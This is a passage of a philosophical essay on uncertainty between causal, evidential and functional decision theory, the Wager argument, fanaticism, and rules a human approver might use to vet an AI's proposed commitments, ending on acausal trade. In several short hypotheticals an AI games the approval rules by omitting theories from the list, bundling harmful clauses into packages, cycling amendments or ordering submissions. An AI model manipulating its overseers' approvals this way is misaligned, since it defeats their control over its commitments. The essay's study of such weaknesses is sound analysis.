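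The Wager also works only if the agent is an altruist. Someone who wanted the cure only for herself would get nothing from distant people's boxes, so her stakes on EDT would not grow. In the dataset contract, the second company's choice affects the first company's profits, so it counts even for a manager who cares only about those profits. For that manager, a million other pairs of companies would add nothing to the $979,000, but a health ministry that valued benefits to strangers would have to count them. An AI trained to care about everyone could therefore calculate far higher stakes than the manager for the same contract, without either of them making a mistake about decision theory.

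### Small influence over many people

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL, is the idea that people should cooperate with distant civilisations that reason as they do. Critics often object that a one-point change in a stranger's behaviour seems too slight to act on. Defenders also have to answer the charge that ECL is a Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets someone's wallet by promising an astronomical reward that is almost certainly a lie.

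*ECL potential objections and FAQ* accepts the charge against anyone who is nearly certain of CDT and cooperates only because of the Wager, but denies that such certainty is justified. For slight influence over each person, it uses a comparison from Caspar Oesterheld, one of the Wager's five authors. If a box holds a million balls and each ball has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly holds quite a few blue balls. Similarly, a slight influence over each of a great many people can be a near-certain influence over some of them.

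That reply depends on the influences being fairly independent. Suppose each of a million people is one percentage point more likely to take one box if she does. If the links are independent, about 10,000 more people will take one box if she does. But there might instead be a 1% chance that her reasoning matches everyone's and a 99% chance that it matches nobody's. The expected number is still 10,000, so the weighting rule treats the two situations the same, although the second looks much more like a mugging.

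### Replacing EDT with FDT

The Wager uses only two features of EDT: it sometimes disagrees with CDT, and in some of those cases it counts correlations with people the choice can't affect. FDT has both features, so MacAskill and colleagues extend the argument to anyone unsure between CDT and FDT. In Moral Newcomb, eleven distant copies running exactly the same decision procedure would be enough to outweigh 99% credence in CDT.

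Weaker resemblance is harder for FDT to handle, because FDT counts a correlation only if it comes from the decision procedure. A thousand people who choose alike because of a shared upbringing might add nothing. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* calls FDT's treatment of near-copies unclear and notes that Sylvester Kollin has questioned whether FDT supports cooperation as broad as its proponents want. So the Wager is weaker for FDT than for EDT. It still works if there are enough close copies, but Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives is not an estimate of how many there are.

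### An infinite universe

Several leading theories in cosmology imply that the universe is infinite. If every physically possible arrangement of matter recurs without end, infinitely many exact copies of the person face the same two boxes. The Wager relies on there being many such copies, but an infinite number makes the totals equal. Under ordinary arithmetic for infinite quantities, infinitely many people who save ten lives each save the same total as infinitely many who save one each, so EDT would have no preference.

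MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem with a principle called Expected Catching Up, which Frank Arntzenius adapted from earlier work by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan. It compares options over larger and larger regions of space and time around the person choosing. If one option has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size, that option is better. CDT's stakes are one life however large the region, while EDT's grow without limit, provided that people who tend to choose as she does outnumber those who tend to do the opposite. So for any credence in EDT above zero, the weighted sum favours taking one box in every region beyond some size. The exchange rate between the theories doesn't matter either, because EDT's stakes eventually exceed any fixed multiple of one life.

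Expected Catching Up can switch to favouring both boxes if the same people are rearranged so that those her opposites save are closest to her, even though nobody's welfare has changed. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, on which two worlds with the same people, each exactly as well off in both, are equally good. Amanda Askell has shown that if we keep Pareto and some other plausible assumptions, many infinite worlds can't be ranked. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that anyone who wants to avoid such widespread incomparability will probably hold a view that supports the Wager.

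On such a view, a person with 50% credence in EDT must make the same choice as a person with one-in-a-trillion credence, so it is hard to see how either is still weighing the theories.

### Evil twins and opposites

Correlation can also reduce EDT's stakes. In the earlier case of the donor with an evil twin, EDT's stakes fell from $9,600 to $4,800, while CDT's stayed at $10,000.

A second evil twin brings EDT's stakes to zero, and adding more raises them in the other direction. With five, EDT favours taking both boxes and has $14,400 at stake, more than CDT. If there were instead one good twin with the donor's values and the same sums, EDT's stakes would be $19,200. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that EDT's stakes stay low only if the good and the harm nearly cancel, which would be a striking coincidence among a vast number of people.

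They say much the same about anti-correlated agents, people who are more likely to take both boxes if she takes one. Unless she has reason to think she is unusual, she should expect, by ordinary induction, that people who reason like her outnumber her opposites. If the opposites were in the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and someone virtually certain of EDT should do so. The authors don't count this as a counterexample, because EDT would still determine the decision.

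The appeal to coincidence is weaker than it seems because EDT uses the balance a person *expects*, which can be even if an exact balance in the universe is very unlikely. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that people like her outnumber her opposites by a million and that the opposites outnumber them by a million. The two possibilities cancel, so the stakes for EDT are again 8.8 lives, even though she is certain that the real numbers are unequal.

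She has some evidence that breaks the tie, since she knows of at least one person with her values and her way of reasoning, but very little is needed. Distant people add 1,760 lives to the case for one box if she moves from 50% to 51% in favour of people like her, and the same number to the case for both boxes if she moves to 49%. With 1% credence in EDT, either figure far outweighs the single life at stake for CDT, so a shift of two percentage points in what is close to a guess reverses the decision.

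A reader's comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* extends this to someone who can't settle on a best guess. Suppose they have 90% credence that distant correlations don't count, in which case an act is worth 10^20. If the correlations do count, the act is worth anything from −5 × 10^50 to 10^51. Weighting by credence gives a range from about −5 × 10^49 to 10^50. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the clear answer from the theory with 90% credence no longer helps, even though the theory with 10% credence doesn't settle the choice either.

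### The choice of scale

Another objection is that giving CDT and EDT the same values unfairly favours EDT. MacAskill and colleagues consider a parallel from population ethics, where total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare and average utilitarianism divides that sum by the number of people. If the two theories agree on what is at stake in a world with one person, then in a world of a billion people, one extra unit of welfare for everybody matters a billion times more on the total view than on the average view. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, weighting by credence increasingly favours the total view and some similar views, even for people who doubt them. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject that way of matching the theories.

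MacAskill and colleagues reply that the parallel fails because the stakes are never higher for the average view under the one-person match, while they are sometimes higher for CDT under the shared scale for decision theories, as in the evil twin case. This is true, but it is an odd defence, since they also argue that such cases are "few and far between". If EDT almost always has more at stake in practice, a constructed exception won't reassure a critic much.

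The better defence is that the scale comes from the person's own values, and nobody chose it to get a particular result. The stakes are large under EDT because of her beliefs about distant people. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd should first question those beliefs or the weighting rule.

### Whether a clear failure should cost EDT all its credence

Critics on internet forums object to the Wager's first step. They argue that if EDT gives a clearly wrong answer to even one problem, it deserves zero credence, and multiplying high stakes by zero gives zero. Heighn, in *All of Heighn's Comments + Replies*, calls XOR Blackmail perhaps the clearest counterexample to EDT.

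In that problem, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest and very accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The letter explains that he sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Given the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house has no termites, so EDT favours paying. But paying doesn't remove termites, so a homeowner who always pays has them just as often as one who never pays, and she also loses $1,000 whenever the house is sound and the letter comes. CDT and FDT therefore both favour refusing.

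Academics also criticize EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with David Lewis that EDT tells people to manage the news, but they don't think Newcomb's problem shows this. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than those of CDT.

Weatherson also observes that for almost any two theories, someone can invent a case in which one does better on average than the other. This is a problem for the forum argument, because CDT also does badly in some cases, and its credence would be threatened too if one clear failure were enough to remove all of a theory's credence. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* describes one such case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, with two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to cause you to take the second bet.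 The first bet wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Ahmed argues that CDT must favour the first bet, because it pays more whether or not the proposition is true. But anyone who takes the first bet is sure to lose $1, and anyone who takes the second is sure to win $1.

A counterexample can still be a good reason to lower one's credence in EDT, but lowering it changes little. In Moral Newcomb, cutting the credence from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of distant people needed from about 1,000 to about 11,000, which is still far below Bostrom's figures. The credence would have to be zero or very close to it, and an intuition about termites can't justify that much confidence that EDT is false. Even zero credence in EDT would leave FDT, which refuses to pay the blackmailer and still takes one box in Moral Newcomb.

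### Domination by an extreme theory

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. One room contains a visible person who has collapsed. The other has a 50% chance of containing four residents and is otherwise empty. A theory with 99% credence counts expected lives, and scores rescuing the visible person −2 and trying to rescue the four −1. A theory with 1% credence treats rescuing the visible person as an overriding duty, and scores the same choices −1,000 and −10,000. Weighted by credence, the totals are −11.98 for the visible person and −100.99 for the four, so the choice favoured by the 1% theory wins.

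Szabo and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For any set of theories, any set of options and any credence, however small, someone can add theories whose combined credence is no greater than that and which then determine the whole ranking.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that one can take an ordinary moral theory and multiply its stakes by a huge number, so that even a small credence in it can decide what to do. The new theory gives the same verdicts for the same reasons, so it is hard to show that it is false. This is harder to do with a decision theory, which takes its values from the person using it, so nobody can simply declare that EDT matters a thousand times more. But a large number of correlated agents can multiply the stakes under EDT in the same way. That number is a matter of fact, which makes it more respectable than an invented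 multiplier but not much easier to check.

The proposed fixes all create new problems. A cap on value, which MacAskill suggested for extreme stakes, would limit how much distant people can add. Baker tests a cap of 100 units on a case where one theory has 100,000 units at stake and 49% credence, while the other has 10,000 units and 51%. The cap reduces both stakes to 100 units, so the less important option wins by two percentage points of credence. Someone might also be unsure whether a cap is right. Baker notes that the Wager's reasoning then applies to the cap itself, because far more is at stake under the uncapped rule.

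Another solution is to rescale the theories so that each has equal influence for equal credence. With two theories and two options, this makes the gap between the options the same size under each theory, so the more credible theory always decides, as it does under My Favourite Theory.

Szabo and colleagues prefer to discard extreme scores. Their trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a chosen share of the credence, and averages the rest. With a 5% trim, an approver with 1% credence in EDT would drop EDT, however many distant people were involved. She would also take both boxes in the first gum case, which weighting was meant to prevent. Their other proposal, the median, can't be dominated by a minority of the credence, but once one theory has more than half, the others have no effect, which they admit may be a serious drawback. An approver could choose a trim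 of 0.1% or 10%, but that choice would largely decide in advance whether the Wager could succeed.

### What the approver ends up deciding

The premises of MacAskill and colleagues have a direct consequence for approval, though they don't discuss it. Suppose that, after the predictor in Moral Newcomb has made her forecast, a medical charity's AI asks permission to commit to taking one box. The AI reports in its memo that a million distant decision-makers face the same request, each correlated with the charity at one percentage point. The director has 1% credence in EDT and her deputy has 0.1%. Under the weighting rule, both should approve, because refusing would require a credence in EDT below about 1 in 88,000.

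If the correlation is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the distant decision-makers only double the stakes under EDT, to 17.6 lives. The break-even credence is then about 5%, and the director and her deputy should both refuse. Settling their disagreement about causation would not change the outcome, but revising the memo's estimate of the correlation would.

Doubting that the million exist does little to stop a small credence in EDT from deciding the choice, because the rule multiplies by the probability that they exist too. For the director, a 1 in 900 chance is enough. The number of correlated agents could also vary far more than people's credences in EDT. Credences of 0.1% and 50% differ by a factor of 500, while Bostrom's estimates for settled space and for a mostly digital future differ by a factor of 10^20.

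The memo also has to count the approvers who use a similar rule on similar requests, because on EDT the director's approval is evidence about others who decide as she does. Counting the AI's own copies instead would give the wrong number, unless approvers elsewhere almost always do what such memos recommend. The director would also need to know whether those approvers share her values, since the same memo would support refusal if enough of them had opposing values.

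Formal work on ECL doesn't supply these figures. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that there may be a wager in favour of such cooperation for anyone with nonzero credence in EDT. But it sets aside how to tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other, which is what the director would most need to know.

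## Accepting only what several theories accept

A director who can't estimate how many distant approvers reason as she does could use an agreement rule instead of weighing the theories. She would approve the commitment only if every theory on her list accepts it. This requires no credences, and a theory can't decide the outcome just because it assigns the highest stakes. But "accepts" can mean several things, and these give different answers even for the dataset contract.

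### Four versions of the rule

Nobody seems to have set out these versions as rules for approving commitments, though each closely resembles ideas in decision theory. V_D(A) is again the value of option A according to theory D. The approver goes ahead with A only if the condition holds for every theory D on the list.

Best-option version: V_D(A) ≥ V_D(B) for every available option B

Baseline version: V_D(A) ≥ V_D(baseline), where the baseline is usually what follows from refusing

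Floor version: V_D(A) ≥ F, where F is the worst expected result the approver will tolerate

Near-best version: V_D(A) ≥ (the highest V_D of any option) − t, where t is a fixed tolerance

The dataset contract offers only two options, signing and refusing, so the best-option and baseline versions are the same test here. Signing fails that test by $1,000 under CDT. It passes the floor version if the manager can tolerate an expected loss of $1,000, the most that signing can cost the company, and the near-best version if the tolerance is at least $1,000.

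The best-option and baseline versions can disagree when there are three options. Suppose the AI offers two drafts of a contract. Compared with refusing, draft A is worth 6 on CDT and 4 on EDT, while draft B is worth 4 on CDT and 6 on EDT. Neither draft is best on both theories, so the best-option version rejects both and the manager refuses, which is the worst option on both theories. The baseline version approves both drafts but doesn't rank them.

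The baseline version must also define "no worse than the baseline" carefully, because a theory may leave two options unranked. FDT does this when nobody can narrow down how much of a correlation comes from shared reasoning. If "no worse" only means "not ranked lower", a theory that doesn't rank the commitment against the baseline counts as accepting it. Hedden's *Parity and Pareto* shows why this is a mistake in the parallel case of people's interests, where a principle worded with "not worse" produces cycles in which each option is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

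The same can happen with theories. Suppose CDT ranks the first of three drafts above the second, EDT ranks the second above the third, FDT ranks the third above the first, and no theory ranks any other pair. Replacing the third draft with the second is an improvement on EDT and "not worse" on CDT and FDT. Replacing the second with the first passes for the same reason, as does replacing the first with the third. An AI could get three amendments approved and end up with the draft it started with. The condition V_D(A) ≥ V_D(baseline) prevents this by requiring each theory to rank the commitment at least as high as the baseline. But an unfinished theory can then block a commitment just because nobody knows how to apply it.

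### What the rule gets right

The baseline version requires the approver to know only which of two options each theory ranks higher, so it would work even for theories that shared no scale. If a commitment passes on every theory in which she has any credence, its weighted value is at least as high as the baseline's, whatever her credences are, and it would also pass under My Favourite Theory. She can therefore approve it without deciding how to combine the theories, which avoids the regress of rules.

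The stranded hitchhiker's binding promise is a commitment of this kind, because CDT and EDT favour it and FDT is indifferent.

MacAskill and colleagues offer two cases that also suit the rule, although they use them to argue for taking decision-theoretic uncertainty into account in general. Almost Equal Amounts is the version of Newcomb's problem with $980,000 in the transparent box, where EDT is indifferent and CDT favours taking both boxes by $980,000. Empty Box reverses this. The transparent box is sure to be empty, and the opaque box holds $1 million if a 99% reliable predictor forecast that the person would take it alone. On CDT, adding an empty box changes nothing. On EDT, the choice matters a great deal:

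One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

It seems clear that a person unsure between the theories should take both boxes in Almost Equal Amounts and one box in Empty Box. Neither theory alone requires both choices, because each is indifferent in one of the cases. The best-option version picks the right option each time, and so does the near-best version with any tolerance below $980,000. The floor version rules out no options, because none of them can lose money in either case.

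These successes depend on an exact tie. If someone removes one dollar from the transparent box in Almost Equal Amounts, EDT favours one box by $1 and CDT favours both by $979,999, so no option is best on both theories. With one box as the baseline, the baseline version would give up $979,999 on CDT to avoid losing $1 on EDT. A tolerance of a dollar or more would prevent this.

### A tolerance for small losses

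MacAskill's Four-box Predictor illustrates the same point with lives at stake. It combines both gum cases, with a predictor who never errs. Two boxes are transparent, one holding a stick of gum and the other a prize worth a million lives. The other two are opaque. The person always takes both opaque boxes and chooses which transparent boxes to add. The first opaque box holds a prize worth a million lives if the predictor forecast that the person would leave the visible gum. The second holds a prize worth a million lives and a stick of gum if the predictor forecast that the person would leave the visible prize.

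Under EDT, the best choice is to add neither transparent box, which saves two million lives and yields a stick of gum. Under CDT, the best choice is to add both, because the opaque boxes are already full or empty. The table shows how far each choice falls short of the best one.

| Transparent boxes added | Shortfall on CDT | Shortfall on EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000,000 lives and a stick of gum | None |
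| Gum only | 1,000,000 lives | 1,000,000 lives, less a stick of gum |
| Prize only | A stick of gum | A stick of gum |
| Both | None | 1,000,000 lives |

Adding only the prize is the safest choice, but it isn't the best on either theory, so the best-option version rejects it, along with everything else. The near-best version, with a tolerance of one stick of gum, accepts only this choice. The baseline version accepts it if the baseline is adding only the gum, but rejects it if the baseline is adding neither box, because it is worse than that baseline by a stick of gum on EDT.

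The obvious way to relax the best-option version makes matters worse. Some decision theorists use a criterion called E-admissibility for people who are unsure of probabilities. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) defines an option as acceptable under this criterion if it has the highest expected utility on at least one of the probability estimates a person considers possible. Applying the same test to decision theories instead of probability estimates would allow adding neither box or adding both, even though each of these choices loses a million lives on one theory, and would rule out the safest choice.

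The near-best version does need someone to set the tolerance. In the dataset contract, neither option passes with a tolerance below $1,000. Signing passes at $1,000 or more, and refusing passes only at $979,000 or more, because it falls that far short on EDT. An approver who looked for the smallest tolerance at which something passes would be choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall, a rule known as minimax regret. When two theories disagree about two options, this rule always follows the theory with more at stake, as the weighted sum does with 50% credence in each theory. She would therefore be using credences again without noticing, and giving EDT a larger one than most decision theorists would.

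A fixed tolerance avoids this but often approves nothing. If preparing the dataset cost $100,000 and the tolerance were $10,000, signing would fall short by $100,000 on CDT and refusing by $880,000 on EDT, so neither option would pass. The manager would then refuse by default, even though refusing fails the test by a wider margin. Whether refusal should be the default is a separate question.

A fixed tolerance also doesn't always prevent large numbers of correlated agents from determining the verdict. In the medical charity's case, with a million distant decision-makers, taking one box loses one life according to CDT, and taking both loses about 88,000 according to EDT. With a tolerance of one life, the near-best version approves one box even if the director has a one-in-a-trillion credence in EDT. The baseline version, with both boxes as the baseline, would reject one box because of the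 single life lost according to CDT, however many distant people were involved.

### Ruling out catastrophe first

The floor version suits an approver who worries more about disaster than about missed gains, but it ignores differences between options that meet the floor. In the Four-box case, a floor of a million lives accepts both the safest choice and taking both transparent boxes, because the visible prize alone meets it. The two choices are treated alike even though they differ by a million lives under EDT.

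The floor version resembles the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid possible catastrophes even if that means giving up large benefits. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) examines formal versions of the principle, including one under which people must always reject the option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, provided the risks aren't negligible and the catastrophes are similarly bad. Stewart proves that anyone who follows this rule can't make even one exception for an option with larger benefits. The proof also covers cases where people can't compare outcomes in value or likelihood, in which defenders had hoped the conflict between the rule and such exceptions would disappear.

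A floor allows trade-offs only among options that meet it. Suppose the approver rejects any commitment whose chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 1,000 on any theory. She could approve a commitment with a 0.9 in 1,000 chance for a trivial gain, but would have to reject one with a 1.1 in 1,000 chance even if it would end a major disease. Setting the floor also requires a way to measure how bad outcomes are, as Stewart points out.

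A floor therefore works better as a first step than as the whole rule. Stewart describes a proposal by Bartha and coauthors to avoid catastrophe first and then maximise expected utility among the remaining options. The philosopher Isaac Levi reversed the order. His rule first keeps only the options that are best on at least one probability estimate, then picks the one with the best worst-case expected utility. Stewart notes in favour of Levi's order that every surviving option has passed some cost-benefit test, though strong believers in precaution may prefer to deal with catastrophe first. Applied to decision theories, however, Levi's first step would remove the safest choice in the Four-box case before worst cases were compared. An approver would do better to apply the floor first and then a tolerance or a weighted sum.

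### Who draws up the list

All four versions depend on which theories are on the list. MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories by how a theory connects an act with its outcomes (evidentially, causally or functionally) and by whether it is updateless or takes account of what the person has already observed ("updateful"). This gives six theories, including an updateful version of FDT that they believe is new to the literature.

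They compare the six on three problems. In Transparent Newcomb, the person can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the second box if she predicted that the person would take only that box after seeing it full. The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the dataset contract, with cooperating in place of signing.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
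|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The six theories don't all agree on any of the problems. Theories on shorter lists agree more often, but how often depends on the problem. Of the 20 possible lists of three theories, ten are unanimous on Newcomb's problem, four on the twin prisoner's dilemma and only two on Transparent Newcomb. A manager who wanted to sign the dataset contract would have to leave out both causal theories, which reject any deal whose only benefit comes through correlation.

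Adding a theory to the list can turn an approval into a refusal but never the reverse. An AI that drafts the list could therefore get a commitment approved by leaving out a theory. An opponent could block almost any commitment by adding one, even one that nobody believes, because it would have the same veto as CDT.

Requiring a minimum credence, say 5%, for a theory to be on the list is the natural remedy, but it brings back the credences that the rule was meant to avoid, and in a cruder form. A single theory with 5.1% credence can block a commitment that would save a million lives according to every other theory, but could not if its credence were 4.9%. The result also depends on how people count theories, as it does under My Favourite Theory. If CDT has 8% credence and someone divides it into two versions with 4% each, neither version can block a commitment, even if both would reject it.

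An approver could instead fix in advance a short list of theories that differ in structure. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT can adequately replace FDT, because the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT needs only observed correlations, so it avoids FDT's problem of working out what depends on a decision procedure. But this may be too optimistic for approving commitments. Two companies might give the same answers because of shared habits unconnected with their reasoning. FDT would ignore that correlation, but updateless EDT might count it, so an approver who replaced FDT could miss a question they ought to ask, which is whether the correlation comes from the companies' reasoning.

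### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Even full agreement can be weak evidence. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines an international organisation that is ready to pay for a bridge between a poor country and its rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the neighbour's goods and customs to replace their old way of life, and would welcome that. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge not to change it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't count this as a reason to build it. The two groups' reasons conflict, and their agreement on the bridge doesn't help an outsider decide between those reasons.

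A board approving an AI's commitments could be in the same position. Suppose the AI wants to sign a binding partnership that might lead to a merger. One director thinks a merger is 80% likely and values it at +10, with −10 for no merger. A second director thinks it is 20% likely and values it at −10, with +10 for no merger.

First director: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

Second director: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = 6

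Both approve. But if they share their evidence and settle on one probability, one director will expect to lose exactly what the other expects to gain. At 70%, the first expects +4 and the second −4. Mongin shows that, on standard assumptions, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes differently.

Decision theories are less prone to this than directors are, because CDT and EDT both take the approver's own values as given. If every theory on the list rates a commitment above refusing, and one of them is correct, then the commitment is a gain by the correct theory, even if the others favour it for different reasons. Mongin considers a stricter principle on which agreement counts only if people share both their probabilities and their values. That would be the wrong test for CDT and EDT, which use different probabilities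 by design.

Theories can still seem to agree only because each is applied to different factual assumptions. In a memo on the dataset contract, an AI might report that CDT favours signing, assuming that the second company will read the signature and respond to it. It might also report that EDT favours signing, assuming that nobody will see the signature but the two companies reason alike. Each calculation is correct on its own assumption. But if the signature is private, CDT favours refusing while EDT favours signing, so the theories disagree. The approver should require the same factual assumptions for every theory.

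Mongin also shows that people can agree about a probability when an outsider can see that they are all wrong. Two people each privately draw a ball from an urn with a few white balls and many black ones, put it back, and judge whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Anyone who draws a white ball will think the other person probably drew a black one, so the total is probably odd. If both report this, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even. Similarly, two auditors might each find one of two faults that cancel each other out. Both would report that a commitment is unsafe, but someone who read both reports would know that it is safe. Mongin notes that the urn problem disappears once the two people hear each other's judgments, so reviewers should compare findings before an approver counts their votes.

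### Packages of commitments

The rule's result can also depend on whether the AI submits proposals separately or together. Suppose that, compared with refusing, one proposal is worth +3 on CDT and −1 on EDT, and another is worth −1 on CDT and +3 on EDT. Each fails the baseline version alone, but together they pass because the pair is worth +2 on both theories. The weighted sum isn't sensitive to bundling in this way, as long as the proposals' values add up. With 50% credence in each theory, each proposal is worth +1 and the pair is worth +2.

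Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, builds an argument on a similar pair of bets. Bet A loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person knows that both bets will be offered, one right after the other, with no new evidence in between. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

Suppose she can only say that the claim is between 10% and 80% likely. At 80%, bet A has an expected loss of $5, and at 10%, bet B has an expected loss of $7.50. If she accepts a bet only when every estimate favours it, she turns both down and misses a certain gain. Someone with a single estimate would accept at least one of them, because bet A is favourable below 60% and bet B above 40%. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person's probabilities are always exact. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective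 probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that a person with inexact probabilities can still choose sensibly over a series of decisions.

An approver is often in a different position from Elga's bettor, because she may not know what the next request will be. If the second proposal may never arrive, she does not give up a certain gain by turning down the first. When she knows that related requests are coming, she can review them together.

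Packages can also be abused. An AI could attach a clause worth −2 on both theories to a proposal worth +3 on both, and the package would still pass the baseline version because it scores +1 on each. The best-option version would reject the package if the proposal were available without the clause. An approver using the baseline version would need the power to strike out clauses, but if she used it on every package, she would also split up the pair of proposals that pass only together.

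The near-best version has the opposite weakness. With a tolerance of $1,000, a manager could approve a hundred dataset contracts one by one, at a total cost of $100,000 according to CDT, even though the same hundred contracts would fail if they were considered together. A running limit on the total shortfall under each theory would prevent this, but which requests used up the limit would then depend on their order.

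### Bewley's rule and inertia

The developed theory closest to the baseline version comes from the economist Truman Bewley, who wanted to explain why people often turn down bets, insurance and investments when they can't put a number on the odds. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), a person has a set of probability estimates and leaves the status quo only for an alternative with a higher expected value under every estimate. Suppose she thinks the chance of some event is between 1/6 and 1/3. She will pay up to about 17 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and will sell such a ticket for no less than about 33 cents. At any price in between, she neither buys nor sells.

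Bewley calls this tendency to stay put inertia. Nobody can lead a person with inertia round in a circle with a series of unexpected offers, taking a little money each time, because she moves only when the move is a gain on all her estimates. But Bewley says inertia is an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not required by it. When the estimates conflict, moving would be just as rational as staying. An approver who refuses whenever the theories disagree therefore needs a reason for that policy beyond the disagreement itself.

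E-admissibility shows that inertia is optional. Decadt and colleagues give an example with two gambles and an option that always pays nothing. Each gamble has an expected loss on some of the permitted estimates, but on every estimate at least one of the two has an expected gain. The option that pays nothing is therefore never the best, so E-admissibility rejects it. Under Bewley's rule, a person who started with that option would keep it, because neither gamble beats it on every estimate.

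Inertia can also leave people worse off by their own standards, as Bewley shows with an example about insurance. A person's future income will be either 3 or 5, and she puts the chance of the lower figure between 1/6 and 1/3. She borrows 2 to spend now. Later she gets an unexpected offer of insurance that pays 2 if her income is low for every 1 it costs her if her income is high. The insurance is worth buying if the chance of a low income is 1/3, but not if it is 1/6, so she doesn't buy it. If she had thought of the insurance at the start, she could have planned to borrow slightly more and buy a little cover if anyone offered it. For every probability in her range, that plan is better than what she did.

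Bewley proves that people who judge new options one at a time can avoid such losses if the options are independent of one another, and he suspects that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Judging one at a time is least safe for commitments on which CDT and EDT disagree, because they fit the independence assumption poorly. Even when their subjects differ, the value of each depends on the same unsettled question of which theory is correct, just as both of Elga's bets depend on the same claim.

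The order of requests matters too, because each approved commitment becomes the new status quo. Draft A of the earlier contract was worth 6 on CDT and 4 on EDT, and draft B was worth 4 on CDT and 6 on EDT. Either draft passes if the alternative is refusing. Once the manager has approved draft A, the baseline version forbids switching to draft B, because the switch would lose 2 on CDT. It would also forbid switching from B to A if B had come first, so the company keeps whichever draft the AI submits first.

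## Testing deals with parties one cannot affect

The two drafts of that contract passed because, under both CDT and EDT, each was worth more than refusing. An acausal deal that requires the approver to give something up can't pass this way. The parties to such a deal have no effect on each other, so giving it up doesn't cause her to get anything back. Her only reason to do so is that the other side may predict what she will do, or may reason as she does.

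All three theories agree about an ordinary contract. Suppose a company can pay 1 for a delivery worth 10, and the courts enforce contracts well enough that the supplier delivers 95% of the time if the company pays and never if it doesn't. Payment causes the delivery, so the theories use the same probabilities and value the contract at 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. An approver can accept it under either standard without any opinion on decision theory. The same is often true of informal cooperation between parties who meet repeatedly, because each can reward or punish what the other did last time.

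### Trade by prediction

*Acausal trade*, a LessWrong reference page, describes two agents who each predict what the other wants and do it, possibly without any direct evidence that the other exists. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) gives the example of a civilisation that cares about animal welfare and another that cares about beautiful paperclips. The first makes some paperclips in exchange for the second giving some animals happy lives.

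Neither party can check that the other has kept its side of the bargain. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes the usual solution, in which each side cooperates if and only if the other does. But this creates a loop, because the first side must work out what the second will do, which depends on what the second expects the first to do, and so on. Critch argues that the two sides can escape the loop without simulating each other, because each can write a short, non-circular formal proof about the other. A reviewer of his essay doubts that this works much beyond simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, partly because searching for such proofs takes too much computation.

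Christiano (2022), in *Three reasons to cooperate*, calls this mechanism, in which one's decision is correlated with the other side's *belief* about it, reciprocity. He thinks that reciprocity alone would rarely be a good reason to cooperate with a stranger in a one-off dilemma, because it requires people to predict each other much better than they can today. One reader replied that he could already predict fairly well which of his friends would cooperate, but he has years of evidence about them, which a distant civilisation would lack about him.

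### Cooperation by correlated reasoning

Oesterheld's own proposal doesn't need mutual prediction. He starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, in which Hofstadter sends the same letter to 20 people chosen because they think alike. Each can either cooperate, which adds $2 to every other player's payoff, or defect, which pays her $5. Defecting leaves a player $5 better off whatever the others do, so CDT favours it. But the players get $38 each if they all cooperate and only $5 each if they all defect. A player who expects the others to reach the same answer as she does therefore has a reason to cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. When he tried a version of the game on his friends and colleagues, 14 defected and six cooperated.

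Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies the same reasoning to distant civilisations. Nobody can send them anything, but some may care about what happens here. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it is left. She could reduce it slightly more, for a gain of 1 by her own values, or help build a society full of art and science, for a gain of 100 by the values of others elsewhere. Someone who values art may face the opposite choice in a world full of suffering. If they reason alike, each does better when they help each other.

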